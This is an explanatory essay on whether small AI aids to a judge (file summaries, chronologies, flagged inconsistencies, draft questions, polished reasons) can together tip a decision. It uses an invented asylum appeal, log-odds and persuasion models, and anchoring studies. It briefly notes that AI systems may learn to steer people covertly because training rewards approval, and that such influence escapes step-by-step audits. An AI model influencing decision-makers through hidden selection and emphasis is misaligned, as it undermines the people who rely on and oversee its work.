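# Whether minor AI subtasks can add up to a decisive influence on a human judgment

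## What it means for minor AI help to decide a judgment

Judges, caseworkers and others who must reach a judgment on evidence often have an assistant read the file, write a summary, note what needs checking and tidy the final text, but make the decision themselves. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of the assistant's work. This looks safer than letting an AI system recommend an outcome, because a human keeps the decision and each piece of help is small. Several small pieces might still settle the outcome together without the decider or anyone else noticing, and that possibility is harder to test.

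### An appeal with five pieces of AI help

Take an invented asylum appeal. The file runs to 400 pages. The appellant says that police detained her for her politics. She dated the detention to March in one interview and to May in a later statement, and a doctor's letter fits either date. An AI system does five things for the tribunal judge:

1. It summarizes the file. The two dates appear on the first page of the summary, the doctor's letter on the third.
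2. It builds a chronology, which places the detention in May and notes the other date.
3. It flags inconsistencies in her account, the two dates among them.
4. It drafts questions for the hearing, most of them about dates.
5. It polishes the judge's draft reasons, so that "unsure about dates" becomes "inconsistent on a material point".

The judge may read any page and ask any question, and she alone decides. She dismisses the appeal. The case is fictional, but its division of labor is plausible. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of the risks of language models in judicial work, is built around distinct stages, such as summarization, at which courts in several countries seek AI help.

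Each of the five jobs is a *subtask*, a bounded piece of work that contributes to a judgment without stating its conclusion. A risk score or a note reading "dismiss" would not qualify. The distinction is not sharp, since a flag labeled "serious credibility concern" comes close to stating a conclusion.

A claim that the AI's work influenced the judge needs a comparison, called the *reference process*. This could be the judge working with no aid, with a competent human assistant, or with a different AI system. Choosing one is harder than it looks. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses the same difficulty for AI influence in general. It points out that a person's earlier state of mind is a poor baseline, because people change their minds anyway and many of the changes are good. A judge who reads nothing is also an odd standard, as is a judge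 who reads 400 pages alone late at night.

The natural comparison is often with a human assistant. A judge writing in Judicature had law clerks and interns summarize portions of trial testimony and compared their summaries with those of an AI tool. Finding influence on the outcome would also require giving each version to a judge and comparing the decisions. The AI's work may also differ in what it leaves out. In *The tool followed my instructions*, a judge's account of working with such a tool, Schlegel observes that it stayed within the framing it was given, whereas an experienced clerk can see the underlying question. In the appeal, a clerk might have asked whether the dates matter at all.

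The AI's work has *decisive influence* if replacing it with the work of the reference process would change the outcome. Even a small influence can be decisive if the judge was close to deciding the other way. Whether it is decisive also depends on the reference process, so the same AI work may be decisive compared with a clerk's work but not compared with no help.

*Combined influence* is the change in outcomes when all the AI subtasks are replaced at once. D(1,1,1,1,1) is the judge's decision when the AI does all five subtasks, and a 0 marks a subtask that a clerk does instead. A one-at-a-time test compares D(1,1,1,1,1) with D(0,1,1,1,1), then with D(1,0,1,1,1), and so on. A test of combined influence compares it with D(0,0,0,0,0). The two tests can give different results because the remaining AI subtasks can make up for the one replaced. If a clerk writes the summary, the AI's flags and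 questions still direct the judge to the dates, and if a clerk writes the questions, she has still read the AI's summary. Any single replacement may therefore leave the dismissal unchanged, while replacing all five leads her to the doctor's letter first and to a different result.

Conversely, a single AI subtask can change the outcome even when the AI's help as a whole does not. Suppose the appeal had succeeded because the AI's questions gave the appellant a chance to explain the dates. If only the questions were replaced, she would lose. If all the AI's work were replaced, she would still win, because the clerk's summary would never have made the dates a problem. Which pattern occurs depends partly on how the separate effects add up or cancel.

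*Steering* is influence that consistently pushes outcomes in one direction that the evidence does not warrant, whether or not anyone intends it. A summarizer that puts contradictions before corroboration in every file might be steering if it causes more appeals to fail than should, but a single flipped appeal is not steering. In disputes over credibility, it can be hard to tell what the evidence warrants, because there is often no independent record of the right answer.

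### One case and a caseload

Nobody can observe decisive influence in a single case. The judge decides the appeal once, and after reading the AI's summary, she cannot decide as if she hadn't. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) describe each case as having two potential decisions, one with the AI's contribution and one without, only one of which happens. They therefore randomize which cases get the AI's contribution and compare the two groups.

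In a study of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit. In a random subset of hearings, the judge also received a recommendation from an algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment. A recommendation is more than a subtask, but the same logic applies. The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation in 69.9% of hearings where the judge didn't see it and 75.5% where the judge did, a rise of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Because there were only two options, any decision the recommendation changed also changed whether the judge and the algorithm agreed. The estimate therefore implies that the recommendation changed at least about one decision in eighteen, though no one can tell which ones.

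The share of Dane County decisions that imposed cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2% without the recommendation to 25.6% with it. The judge imposed cash bail less often where the algorithm favored release and more often where it favored cash. These shifts nearly canceled out, so the overall rate alone would have made the tool appear to have no effect. The judge's misclassification rate did not change either. Measuring influence over a caseload therefore requires both the share of outcomes that flip and the balance of their directions.

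### From whom the influence is hidden

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, call an influence hidden when the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware by trying to understand what shaped the decision. In the appeal, the AI's work could influence the judge in this way through several known psychological effects. *Anchoring* is the pull of a first number, impression or source on a later judgment; here the anchor could be the first page of the summary. *Framing* is a change in judgment caused by how the same facts are described, as when "gave two dates" replaces "corrected the date". *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or to miss what it fails to mark, instead of checking for oneself, as when a judge studies the flagged passages and skims the rest. *Overreliance* means accepting AI output that is wrong,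 such as a chronology that misreads a date, whereas anchoring and framing can occur even when the output contains no mistake.

Being free to edit an AI's suggestions does little to protect people from influence they don't notice. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written an opinion piece with an AI system suggesting text, and analyzed logs of 1,291 such sessions. The suggestions introduced directions that the writers then developed without noticing the influence. The writers felt in full control because they could always change the text. However, the researchers deliberately created an extreme case by prompting the model to take sides, and writing an opinion piece about social media differs from judging a file. The study makes unnoticed influence on the judge's questions and reasons plausible, but it does not establish how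 common such influence is.

The parties see less than the judge does. The appellant's lawyer can challenge a sentence in the written reasons, but can't challenge the order in which the judge read the papers unless the tribunal discloses the summary and the flags. Similarly, the Dane County trial was designed on the assumption that arrestees did not know whether the judge had the recommendation.

An auditor who checks each step separately would pass all five. The summary matches the file, the chronology is right, the inconsistencies are real, the questions are fair and the polished sentence is defensible. The tilt lies in selection and emphasis, and becomes visible only when someone compares the five outputs side by side. The auditor may not even have the outputs. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman warn in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that if judges were anchoring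 on answers from consumer chatbots, it would be difficult to detect for lack of documentation.

A regulator who classifies tools one by one can also miss their combined influence on a decision. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) examine the European Union's restriction on significant decisions made solely by automated means. They argue that focusing on the final step may distract from earlier automated steps, which can rule out some outcomes despite human input. Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, considers this perhaps the most significant problem they raise, because the earlier steps shape the choices open to the final decision-maker.

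Minor AI help can decide a judgment without anyone intending to manipulate the person making it. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden, intentional influence that targets a person's weaknesses in decision-making. Carroll and colleagues separate four elements (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and stress that AI systems may learn to influence people without their designers intending it, by imitating human text or because training rewards approval. A summarizer could learn to lead with a striking contradiction simply because readers rated such summaries as useful.

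Decisive influence can also make a judgment more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted judgment by default. Of these, 4% had defects that should have barred judgment entirely, and another 10% had inconsistencies that called for a smaller award. In tests, an AI assistant that cites its sources cut reviewers' errors by up to 62% on requirements that demand a long document search. An assistant that finds a barring defect changes the outcome, and a court should want that kind of decisive influence. The same is true in the asylum appeal if the AI's summary mentions a doctor's letter on page 380 that a tired reader would have missed.

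### What human helpers already do

Advocates choose which facts to stress, and the order of the papers determines what a judge reads first. Clerks, the legally trained assistants of judges, do most of what the AI does in the example. Holvast and Mascini (2020), in *Is the Judge or the Clerk Making the Decision?*, tested clerks' influence on Dutch administrative judges. The judges read a fictional case about a mayor's order to evict a mother and three children after drugs were found in their home. Some also received a clerk's memo stressing the points for suspending the order, some received one stressing the points against, and the rest received no memo. Neither memo explicitly recommended a decision. The judges rated how likely they were to suspend the order on a scale from 1 to 10. Their average was 7.0 with the favorable memo, 5.3 with no memo and 5.0 with the unfavorable one.

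That is a sizable effect from emphasis alone, though the estimate comes from 63 judges who knew what the survey was about. The effect also depends on the reference process. The unfavorable memo lowered the average by two points compared with the favorable memo, but had no detectable effect compared with no memo.

Clerks' measured influence on real votes is more modest. *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) inferred the politics of US Supreme Court clerks from their political donations. It estimated that a justice casts about 4% more conservative votes in a term with his or her most conservative clerks than in a term with the most liberal ones. The figure rises to 12% in closely divided cases, 17% in high-profile ones and 22% in legally significant ones. If clerks worked mainly by slanting the material they prepare, "consciously or unconsciously", one would expect the strongest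 effect in minor cases, where the justice pays least attention. The effect is instead larger in high-profile and legally significant cases, which the paper tentatively interprets as a sign of open persuasion. This is some evidence against the idea that quiet preparatory work is what moves judges.

An AI system that influences a judge does what clerks already do, but it could do so on a larger scale, more uniformly, and with errors that lean in the same direction. A clerk's habits affect the cases of one judge or one court, while a summarizer's tendencies affect every tribunal that uses the product. Judges can also choose clerks who differ from one another, and Justice Antonin Scalia often deliberately hired liberal "counter-clerks". A second AI system may be less useful as a check on the first, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim,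 Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found something similar in forecasting. Older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. All three leaned toward "yes". Neither study looked at summaries of case files, so applying the result to tribunals is a reasonable guess.

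Human institutions can also be uniform. Most US Supreme Court justices have shared a pool of clerks, in which one clerk writes a memo on each petition for all the participating justices. According to ABA Journal's *Clerks Avoid Getting Their DIGs In*, the law professor David Stras found that the pool recommended hearing fewer cases, term after term, than the Court heard. The memos leaned against hearing cases, and the justices did not fully follow them.

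Resistance may be common with AI too. Spiro looked for signs that expert human forecasts had drifted toward the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared and found none, although the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The human forecasters' errors had resembled the models' before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that the models picked up old biases more than they introduced new ones. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI decision aids have so far changed pretrial rulings and sentences only modestly, if at all. Many of those aids openly give the judge a risk score or a recommendation, which she can discount. A summary gives her no conclusion to discount, so it could influence her less than a score or be harder to resist.

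## Formal arguments: when small influences add up and when they cancel

Simple models can show when five harmless-looking subtasks could together decide an appeal, and what would prevent that. They cannot show how strongly real AI tools influence decisions, and the numbers in the asylum examples below are invented.

### Five small steps in log-odds

Probabilities are awkward to add, because a push that takes one case from 50% to 60% cannot add 10 points to a case already at 95%. Odds are easier to combine. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1−p), so a probability of 40% means odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, multiplies the odds by a factor for each independent piece of evidence. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives the *log-odds* and turns this multiplication into addition.

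Suppose the judge would have a 40% chance of refusing the asylum appeal if a clerk did all five subtasks. Suppose also that each subtask the AI takes over multiplies the odds of refusal by 1.35, which adds 0.30 to the log-odds.

| AI subtasks | Odds of refusal | Log-odds | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | −0.41 | 40% |
| Summary | 0.90 | −0.11 | 47% |
| + chronology | 1.22 | 0.19 | 55% |
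| + flags | 1.64 | 0.49 | 62% |
| + questions | 2.21 | 0.79 | 69% |
| + polished reasons | 2.99 | 1.09 | 75% |

No single step moves the probability by more than 7.5 percentage points, but together they move it by 35. Testing one subtask at a time would miss most of the combined effect, because handing a single subtask back to the clerk lowers refusal only from 75% to 69%. A drop that small also takes a large sample to detect.

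The same five steps have much less effect in a lopsided case, where they would take an appeal from 5% to 19%, or from 95% to 99%.

If each subtask still pushes by 0.30 but is independently and equally likely to help or hurt the appellant, the total shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.30 × √5, or about 0.67. All five pushes point toward refusal in only one appeal in 32. Over a large caseload, the refusal rate rises only from 40% to about 41%. The chance of refusal in an individual appeal still changes by 13 percentage points on average, rising in some appeals and falling in others, much as in the Dane County bail study.

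Whether the steps share a direction matters more than how large each one is. If n steps of size s all point the same way, they shift the log-odds by n × s, but if their directions are random, the shift is typically s × √n. Suppose each of twenty steps multiplies the odds by 1.08, which moves the probability by less than two percentage points. If all twenty point toward refusal, they raise its probability from 40% to 76%, slightly further than the five larger steps did. If their directions are random, their total shift in log-odds has a standard deviation of only 0.34.

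Random influences cancel over a caseload only if their directions change from case to case. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models chains of fallible evaluators in log-odds and separates noise, which varies with every judgment, from bias, which stays with the evaluator. Suppose a tribunal buys five tools from five unrelated vendors, and each has a fixed lean of 0.30 in a direction that nobody chose. The leans cannot cancel completely because five is odd. A net lean of at least 0.30 would remain and steer every appeal the same way, even though the tools have nothing in common.

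If the five subtasks bring out five separate facts that count against the appellant, a good judge should end up near 75%, because separate pieces of evidence ought to add up. The cumulative effect is a concern only when the subtasks all push the judge in the same direction because of the tool rather than the contents of the case file.

### Why one model's errors may point the same way

Using one model for every subtask makes the subtasks' influences more likely to push in the same direction. In Arbuzov's model, an evaluator who works at two stages brings the same bias to both. For example, a language model that tends to treat any difference between two statements as a contradiction would put the two dates at the top of the summary, flag them, draft questions about them and word the reasons more strongly.

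Running each subtask in a fresh session would not fix this. *Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one model extracted recommendations from articles, checked them and then graded them, with no memory from one stage to the next. The model could not defend its earlier output because it had no record of producing it. But the researchers acknowledge that any systematic habit of interpretation would appear at all three stages, and they used human validation to address this.

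One subtask may also use the output of another. If the model drafts its questions from its own list of flags, one misread date produces both a bad flag and a bad question. The two then err in the same direction, even if the model has no overall bias.

Using different models for different subtasks should help, though perhaps less than a buyer would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges whose errors correlate at ρ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k−1)ρ) independent judges, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The comparable figure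 for human annotators was 5.8.

Copies of a single model do even worse. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and their market was no more accurate than a single copy.

In Kohli's experiment, all nine models were wrong together on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. In about half of these joint mistakes, the models labelled the pair a contradiction when the human majority did not, although contradictions made up only 16.5% of the correct answers. This is especially relevant to the asylum appeal because, if models that flag inconsistencies in case files share this tendency, a second model will often confirm the first one's false alarms. However, pairs of short sentences are very different from a 400-page file, and the models date from 2024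 and 2025.

The reason models from rival companies fail alike is less certain. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and a common underlying architecture. Shared instructions may also contribute. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of AI systems that grade other AI output, found that mixing model families did not by itself make errors independent when all the models used the same prompt. A tribunal that tells every tool to "identify credibility issues" might likewise lead them to make similar errors.

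Some of the apparent agreement could be an artifact of how researchers measure it. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim that models agree too much depends on a baseline for how much independent models would agree. Two unrelated models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will look correlated. Kohli controlled for difficulty, measured by disagreement among the human annotators. Difficulty explained about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. On a finer measure, it explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset. Most of the gap remains, though human disagreement may miss questions that are easy for people and hard for any language model.

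The argument has a larger gap. These experiments compare different models, or copies of one model, on the same question. The argument requires one model's summary, flags and questions to lean the same way in the same file, and errors on such different tasks could be less alike. If the five steps were correlated at 0.39 within each file, the standard deviation of their total would rise from 0.67 to 1.07. A typical swing would then move a 40% case to 66% or 19%, compared with 57% or 25% if the steps were independent. The swings would still balance out over the caseload unless the model also leaned the same way from file to file.

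Such a lean matters more when many institutions use the same tool. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan. A shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker separately, yet its correlated failures can leave society worse off than a mix of noisier, independent evaluators would. But a uniform lean is harmless in some procedures. Arbuzov notes that when an agency ranks applicants for a fixed number of places, a tool that lowers everyone equally changes nobody's rank. Asylum appeals have no such quota. Each must meet a fixed standard, so the lean affects how many succeed.

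Arbuzov's framework has had little testing. It offers mechanisms for 31 known patterns in group decisions, but Arbuzov compares predicted magnitudes with measurements only for peer review, where two committees independently judged the same conference papers. For 2014, the model predicted that 48.1% of the papers one committee accepted would not be accepted by the other, and the measured figure was 49.5%. Arbuzov calls this a weak test because the calculation uses the measured correlation between the committees as an input.

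### When the steps stop adding

Log-odds add only when the pieces of evidence are independent, and much of the AI's work in the appeal repeats one fact. Suppose the 40% is now the judge's own belief that the appellant's account is untrue, and the discrepancy between the two dates justifies multiplying the odds by 1.35 once. If she realizes that the summary, chronology, flag, questions and reworded reasons all concern that discrepancy, she moves to 47% and stays there. If she counts each of the five as new evidence, she reaches 75%, even if every output is accurate.

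People seem to find this kind of discounting hard. In an experiment by Mayskaya and Li Song (2017), participants passed information around a simple four-person network and appeared not to allow for repetition in what they received. Part of this was reasonable, since they also had to allow for other people's mistakes. A judge may have an easier task because she knows all five outputs come from one system. But she could still struggle to recognize the same discrepancy once it has turned into a question, an answer at the hearing and a sentence in her own draft.

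Even partial discounting greatly reduces the combined shift. If each repetition has half the effect of the one before, the probability rises from 40% to 47, 51, 53, 54 and 54%, a total of 14 points instead of 35. Further subtasks cannot raise it above 55%.

Correction by later steps can have the same effect. If a check removes half of the accumulated shift before each new subtask adds its 0.30, the sequence of probabilities is identical. The appeal includes such checks, since the judge may open the original interview and the appellant's lawyer may explain the dates. But a check with the same error won't remove it. Questions drafted by the same model let the appellant explain the dates, but may never bring up the doctor's letter.

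The steps could also reinforce each other. A judge who has read about a contradiction on the first page may take a later flag more seriously, so that the second step multiplies the odds by more than 1.35. The combined shift would then exceed the sum of the separate ones. The formal model does not show whether reinforcement or saturation is more common.

People may also give AI output too little weight. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that participants did this, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. Such overconfidence would shrink every step in the table. However, the participants saw an explicit prediction they could compare with their own view. A judge might regard what she learns from an AI summary as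 her own reading of the file, and overconfidence would then protect the AI's influence.

### When the judge knows that someone chose the evidence

A perfectly rational judge would not make the mistake of double counting, but she could still be influenced. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who reasons flawlessly, hears nothing false and knows how the prosecutor selected the evidence, yet convicts twice as many defendants as she would with full information.

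In their example, the prosecutor and the judge agree that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full result.

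With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor does better with an imperfect one. Let it return "g" for every guilty defendant and, with probability x, for an innocent one, with "i" as the only other result. When the judge sees "g", Bayes's rule gives

P(guilty | g) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

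The probability of guilt given "g" is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7x is no more than 0.3, so the prosecutor can raise x to 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, "g" then comes up for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 60, even though she knows half of them are innocent, because each defendant's probability of guilt just meets the 0.5 threshold.

The prosecutor cannot get more than 60% of defendants convicted. A rational judge's beliefs, averaged over all the results she might see, must equal the belief she started with, a condition Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. If she convicts a share c of defendants and her belief in guilt is at least 0.5 each time, then 0.5c cannot exceed her starting belief of 0.3, so c is at most 0.6.

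More generally, the cap is the prior probability of guilt divided by the judge's threshold. A judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants, only slightly more than the 30% who are guilty. A demanding standard therefore limits this kind of influence but does not eliminate it. Robertson similarly finds that the prosecutor gains even when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, as long as the prosecutor does not underestimate that aversion.

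In this model, selected evidence does not leave a rational judge worse off than no evidence, as long as she knows how it was selected. With the prosecutor's evidence, she gets 70 verdicts out of 100 right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking. She is worse off if the reference process is a full investigation, which would have given her 100 correct verdicts.

The calculation depends only on which evidence reaches the judge in which cases, so it can apply even to an AI summarizer that has no aim. A rule like "report every contradiction, and corroboration if there is room" could work like the prosecutor's choice of tests, whether it came from an instruction, a product team or an accident of training. Such a rule can change the outcome a great deal because the decision is all-or-nothing, and the judge's belief after "g" only has to reach the threshold.

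How well the model fits an AI aid depends on two of its assumptions. One is that the sender commits to a way of producing evidence before knowing what it will show. Kamenica (2019) notes that the same outcomes arise without full commitment if the sender publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable facts to disclose. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* shows that persuasion becomes weaker when the judge has less reason to trust the sender to report honestly. Software with fixed instructions probably meets the commitment assumption better than a human advocate, because its procedure is set before anyone knows what the file contains.

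The other assumption, that the judge knows the selection rule, is much less realistic. The judge in the appeal has never seen the summarizer's instructions and could not predict its habits from them even if she had. Without that knowledge, the 60% cap no longer holds. If the judge in the example wrongly believed that "g" came from a reliable test, the prosecutor could use a test that always returned "g", and she would convict all 100 defendants, 70 of them wrongly. She might eventually notice that she was convicting far more people than the 30% she believed to be guilty, but only if she tracked her decisions over many cases and had a sound idea of the true rate.

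### Reading silence as bad news

A judge might protect herself by assuming the worst about whatever the sender leaves out. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) shows that this can force full disclosure. In his model, a salesman knows several facts about a product. He may conceal any of them but may not lie, and the buyer can tell when he is withholding something.

Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10. A seller whose product is a 10 will reveal its quality, because if he keeps quiet the buyer will assume it is lower. Silence then implies a quality of 9 or less, so the seller with a 9 has a reason to speak. In what economists call unravelling, the same reasoning applies to the 8, the 7 and so on, until silence can only mean a 1.

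Milgrom's more general proof uses averages. A seller can always disclose everything, so he will be vague only if vagueness gives the buyer at least as good an impression as the truth would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never below what full disclosure would give. But a rational buyer's estimates must be right on average, so they cannot be above it either.

In the appeal, a judge who knew that the summarizer favored refusal could reason the same way. If the summary did not mention medical evidence, she would assume that the file contained some and that it helped the appellant. She would then look for the doctor's letter or decide as though she had read it.

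This defense fails when the judge cannot tell whether anything is missing. Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can check even a claim like "I have reported everything I know." *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyzes the case where the seller's research is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with bad results can then stay silent and pass for one with no results, so some information always remains hidden.

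A summary creates the same difficulty. Imagine 100 appeals, 50 of which include a supportive medical letter, and a tool that omits the letter from its summary in 10 of those 50. The judge sees no mention of a letter in 60 summaries, but 10 of those appeals include one. If she always assumes the tool left out a letter, she will be wrong five times out of six, and if she always assumes there was no letter, she will overlook evidence supporting ten appellants. She can avoid both errors by searching the file, but that takes the time the summary was meant to save.

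Summaries are also short, so omission is normal and proves little. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only k of the available facts and finds an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the k most favorable. The buyer therefore assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. Suppose the asylum file contains ten facts for the appellant and ten against, and the summary has room for five. A tool biased toward refusal could truthfully list five facts against her. A judge who knew of this bias would learn only that the file held at least five such facts, but a judge who took the five as typical of the file would think her case hopeless.

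Real readers tend to be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favorable information and withheld the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told. Judges in credibility disputes rarely get such feedback because they seldom learn whether they were right.

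Skeptical readers also need to know what bias to look for. The buyer knows that the salesman wants a sale, whereas the judge may not know which way her summarizer leans, or whether it leans at all. The appellant's lawyer could fill the gap by pointing to the letter. But Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between informed parties does not generally bring out all the relevant information unless their interests are sufficiently opposed. An adversarial hearing may come close to meeting that condition, but the lawyer can only correct an omission that he or she knows about.

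### When splitting the question changes the answer

An assistant that presents full and balanced evidence can still influence a judgment if it decides how to divide up the question. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) discuss a court of three judges that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

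| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent and answers honestly. The defendant wins by two votes to one if the court votes on liability, but loses if it votes on the two component questions and draws the conclusion from the results. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit prefer the broader name *discursive dilemma* because it can arise in any group that reasons from shared premises. With three component questions, splitting the decision can overturn even a unanimous view. In another of their examples, three employees all oppose giving up a pay rise to fund a safety device, but a majority accepts each of the three premises that together support doing so.

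List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond simple majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent group judgments if it accepts every combination of rational individual views, counts all members equally and treats all propositions by the same rule. A court has to give up one of these requirements, and it is not obvious which. Kornhauser and Sager, who first analyzed the paradox, admitted that "we have no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" (quoted in Grossi and Pigozzi, *Judgment Aggregation*, 2012).

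Whoever writes the list of questions can exploit this. In an example from Dietrich's *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (2016), most members of a central bank's board believe that prices will not rise, but the chair wants the opposite finding. The chair replaces that question with two others, whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. Different majorities say yes to each, and together the answers imply that prices will rise. Dietrich shows that almost every voting rule that does not simply adopt one member's views is open to some manipulation of this kind. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a flying club's vote on which aircraft to buy. The researchers were members of the club and had a chance to shape the agenda, and they concluded that control of the agenda alone can sometimes control a group's decision. In later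 experiments, reported in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob found that a designer could steer a group by dividing its choices among subcommittees, and that participants thought the process fair.

These results concern groups. A single judge with settled, consistent views cannot run into the same problem, but she can run into a related one if she turns each uncertain answer into a plain yes or no. Suppose she thinks it 70% likely that there was a valid contract and, independently, 70% likely that the defendant's conduct was a breach. Each point is more likely than not, so a checklist would lead her to find the defendant liable, even though the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. With five independent required findings at 85% each, the probability that all hold is only 44%.

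Splitting has the opposite effect when any one ground is enough. Suppose the asylum appellant needs only one of three independent grounds to be true, and the judge thinks each has a 30% chance. If the AI drafts a separate question for each ground and the judge accepts only those that are more likely than not, she answers no three times and refuses the appeal. Yet the chance that at least one ground is true is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The remedy is to carry the uncertainty about each part through to the final question, which is difficult if the AI's notes record only the answers.

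## Experiments on anchors, frames and AI summaries

The steps of 0.30 in the asylum example are invented, but experiments can measure how far a single aid moves a judgment. Psychologists have studied the effects of wording and irrelevant numbers since the 1970s, and several teams have recently run similar experiments with AI summaries.

### Framing and anchoring before AI

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. The first would result in 400 deaths, while the second had a one-third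 chance of no deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600. In this group, 22% chose the first program.

Klein and colleagues repeated the problem with more than 6,000 participants for the Many Labs replication project (2014) and found the same effect, but at a little over half its original size.

Irrelevant details of presentation affect judges too. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, by Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, reports studies with more than 600 trial judges in three countries. Judges imposed shorter sentences in hypothetical cases when they had to state them in months rather than years.

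Two possible wordings in an AI summary seldom mean exactly the same thing. "Gave two dates" and "corrected the date" imply different things about the appellant, so a judge who reacts differently to them is not necessarily being irrational. The choice of wording becomes a problem when nothing in the file supports one over the other.

Research on anchoring comes closer to the appeal, because some of the professionals studied had plenty of other information. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) sent real estate agents to look around a house that was for sale. They gave all the agents the same detailed information about it, but varied the asking price. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The valuations differed by about $7,400, or 41% of the $18,000 difference in asking prices. Psychologists call this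 percentage the anchoring index. For students with no real estate experience, it was 48%.

The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them. The agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighborhood and their own judgment, as Requarth (2026) recounts in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*. A later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an even higher index among agents, 67%. Giving some weight to an asking price is reasonable, since it usually reflects an informed estimate of the house's value. The denial is more worrying for courts, because a judge who sincerely says she disregarded an AI summary could be just as mistaken.

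Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, used plainly uninformative anchors. They gave legal professionals a criminal case and a demand for a particular sentence. In one study, the demand came from someone with no role in the case. In another, the researchers told participants that it was chosen at random. In the last, participants produced it themselves by throwing dice, which were loaded so that the total was always 3 or 9. Participants who threw a 3 sentenced a shoplifter to about five months on average, compared with about eight months for those who threw a 9.

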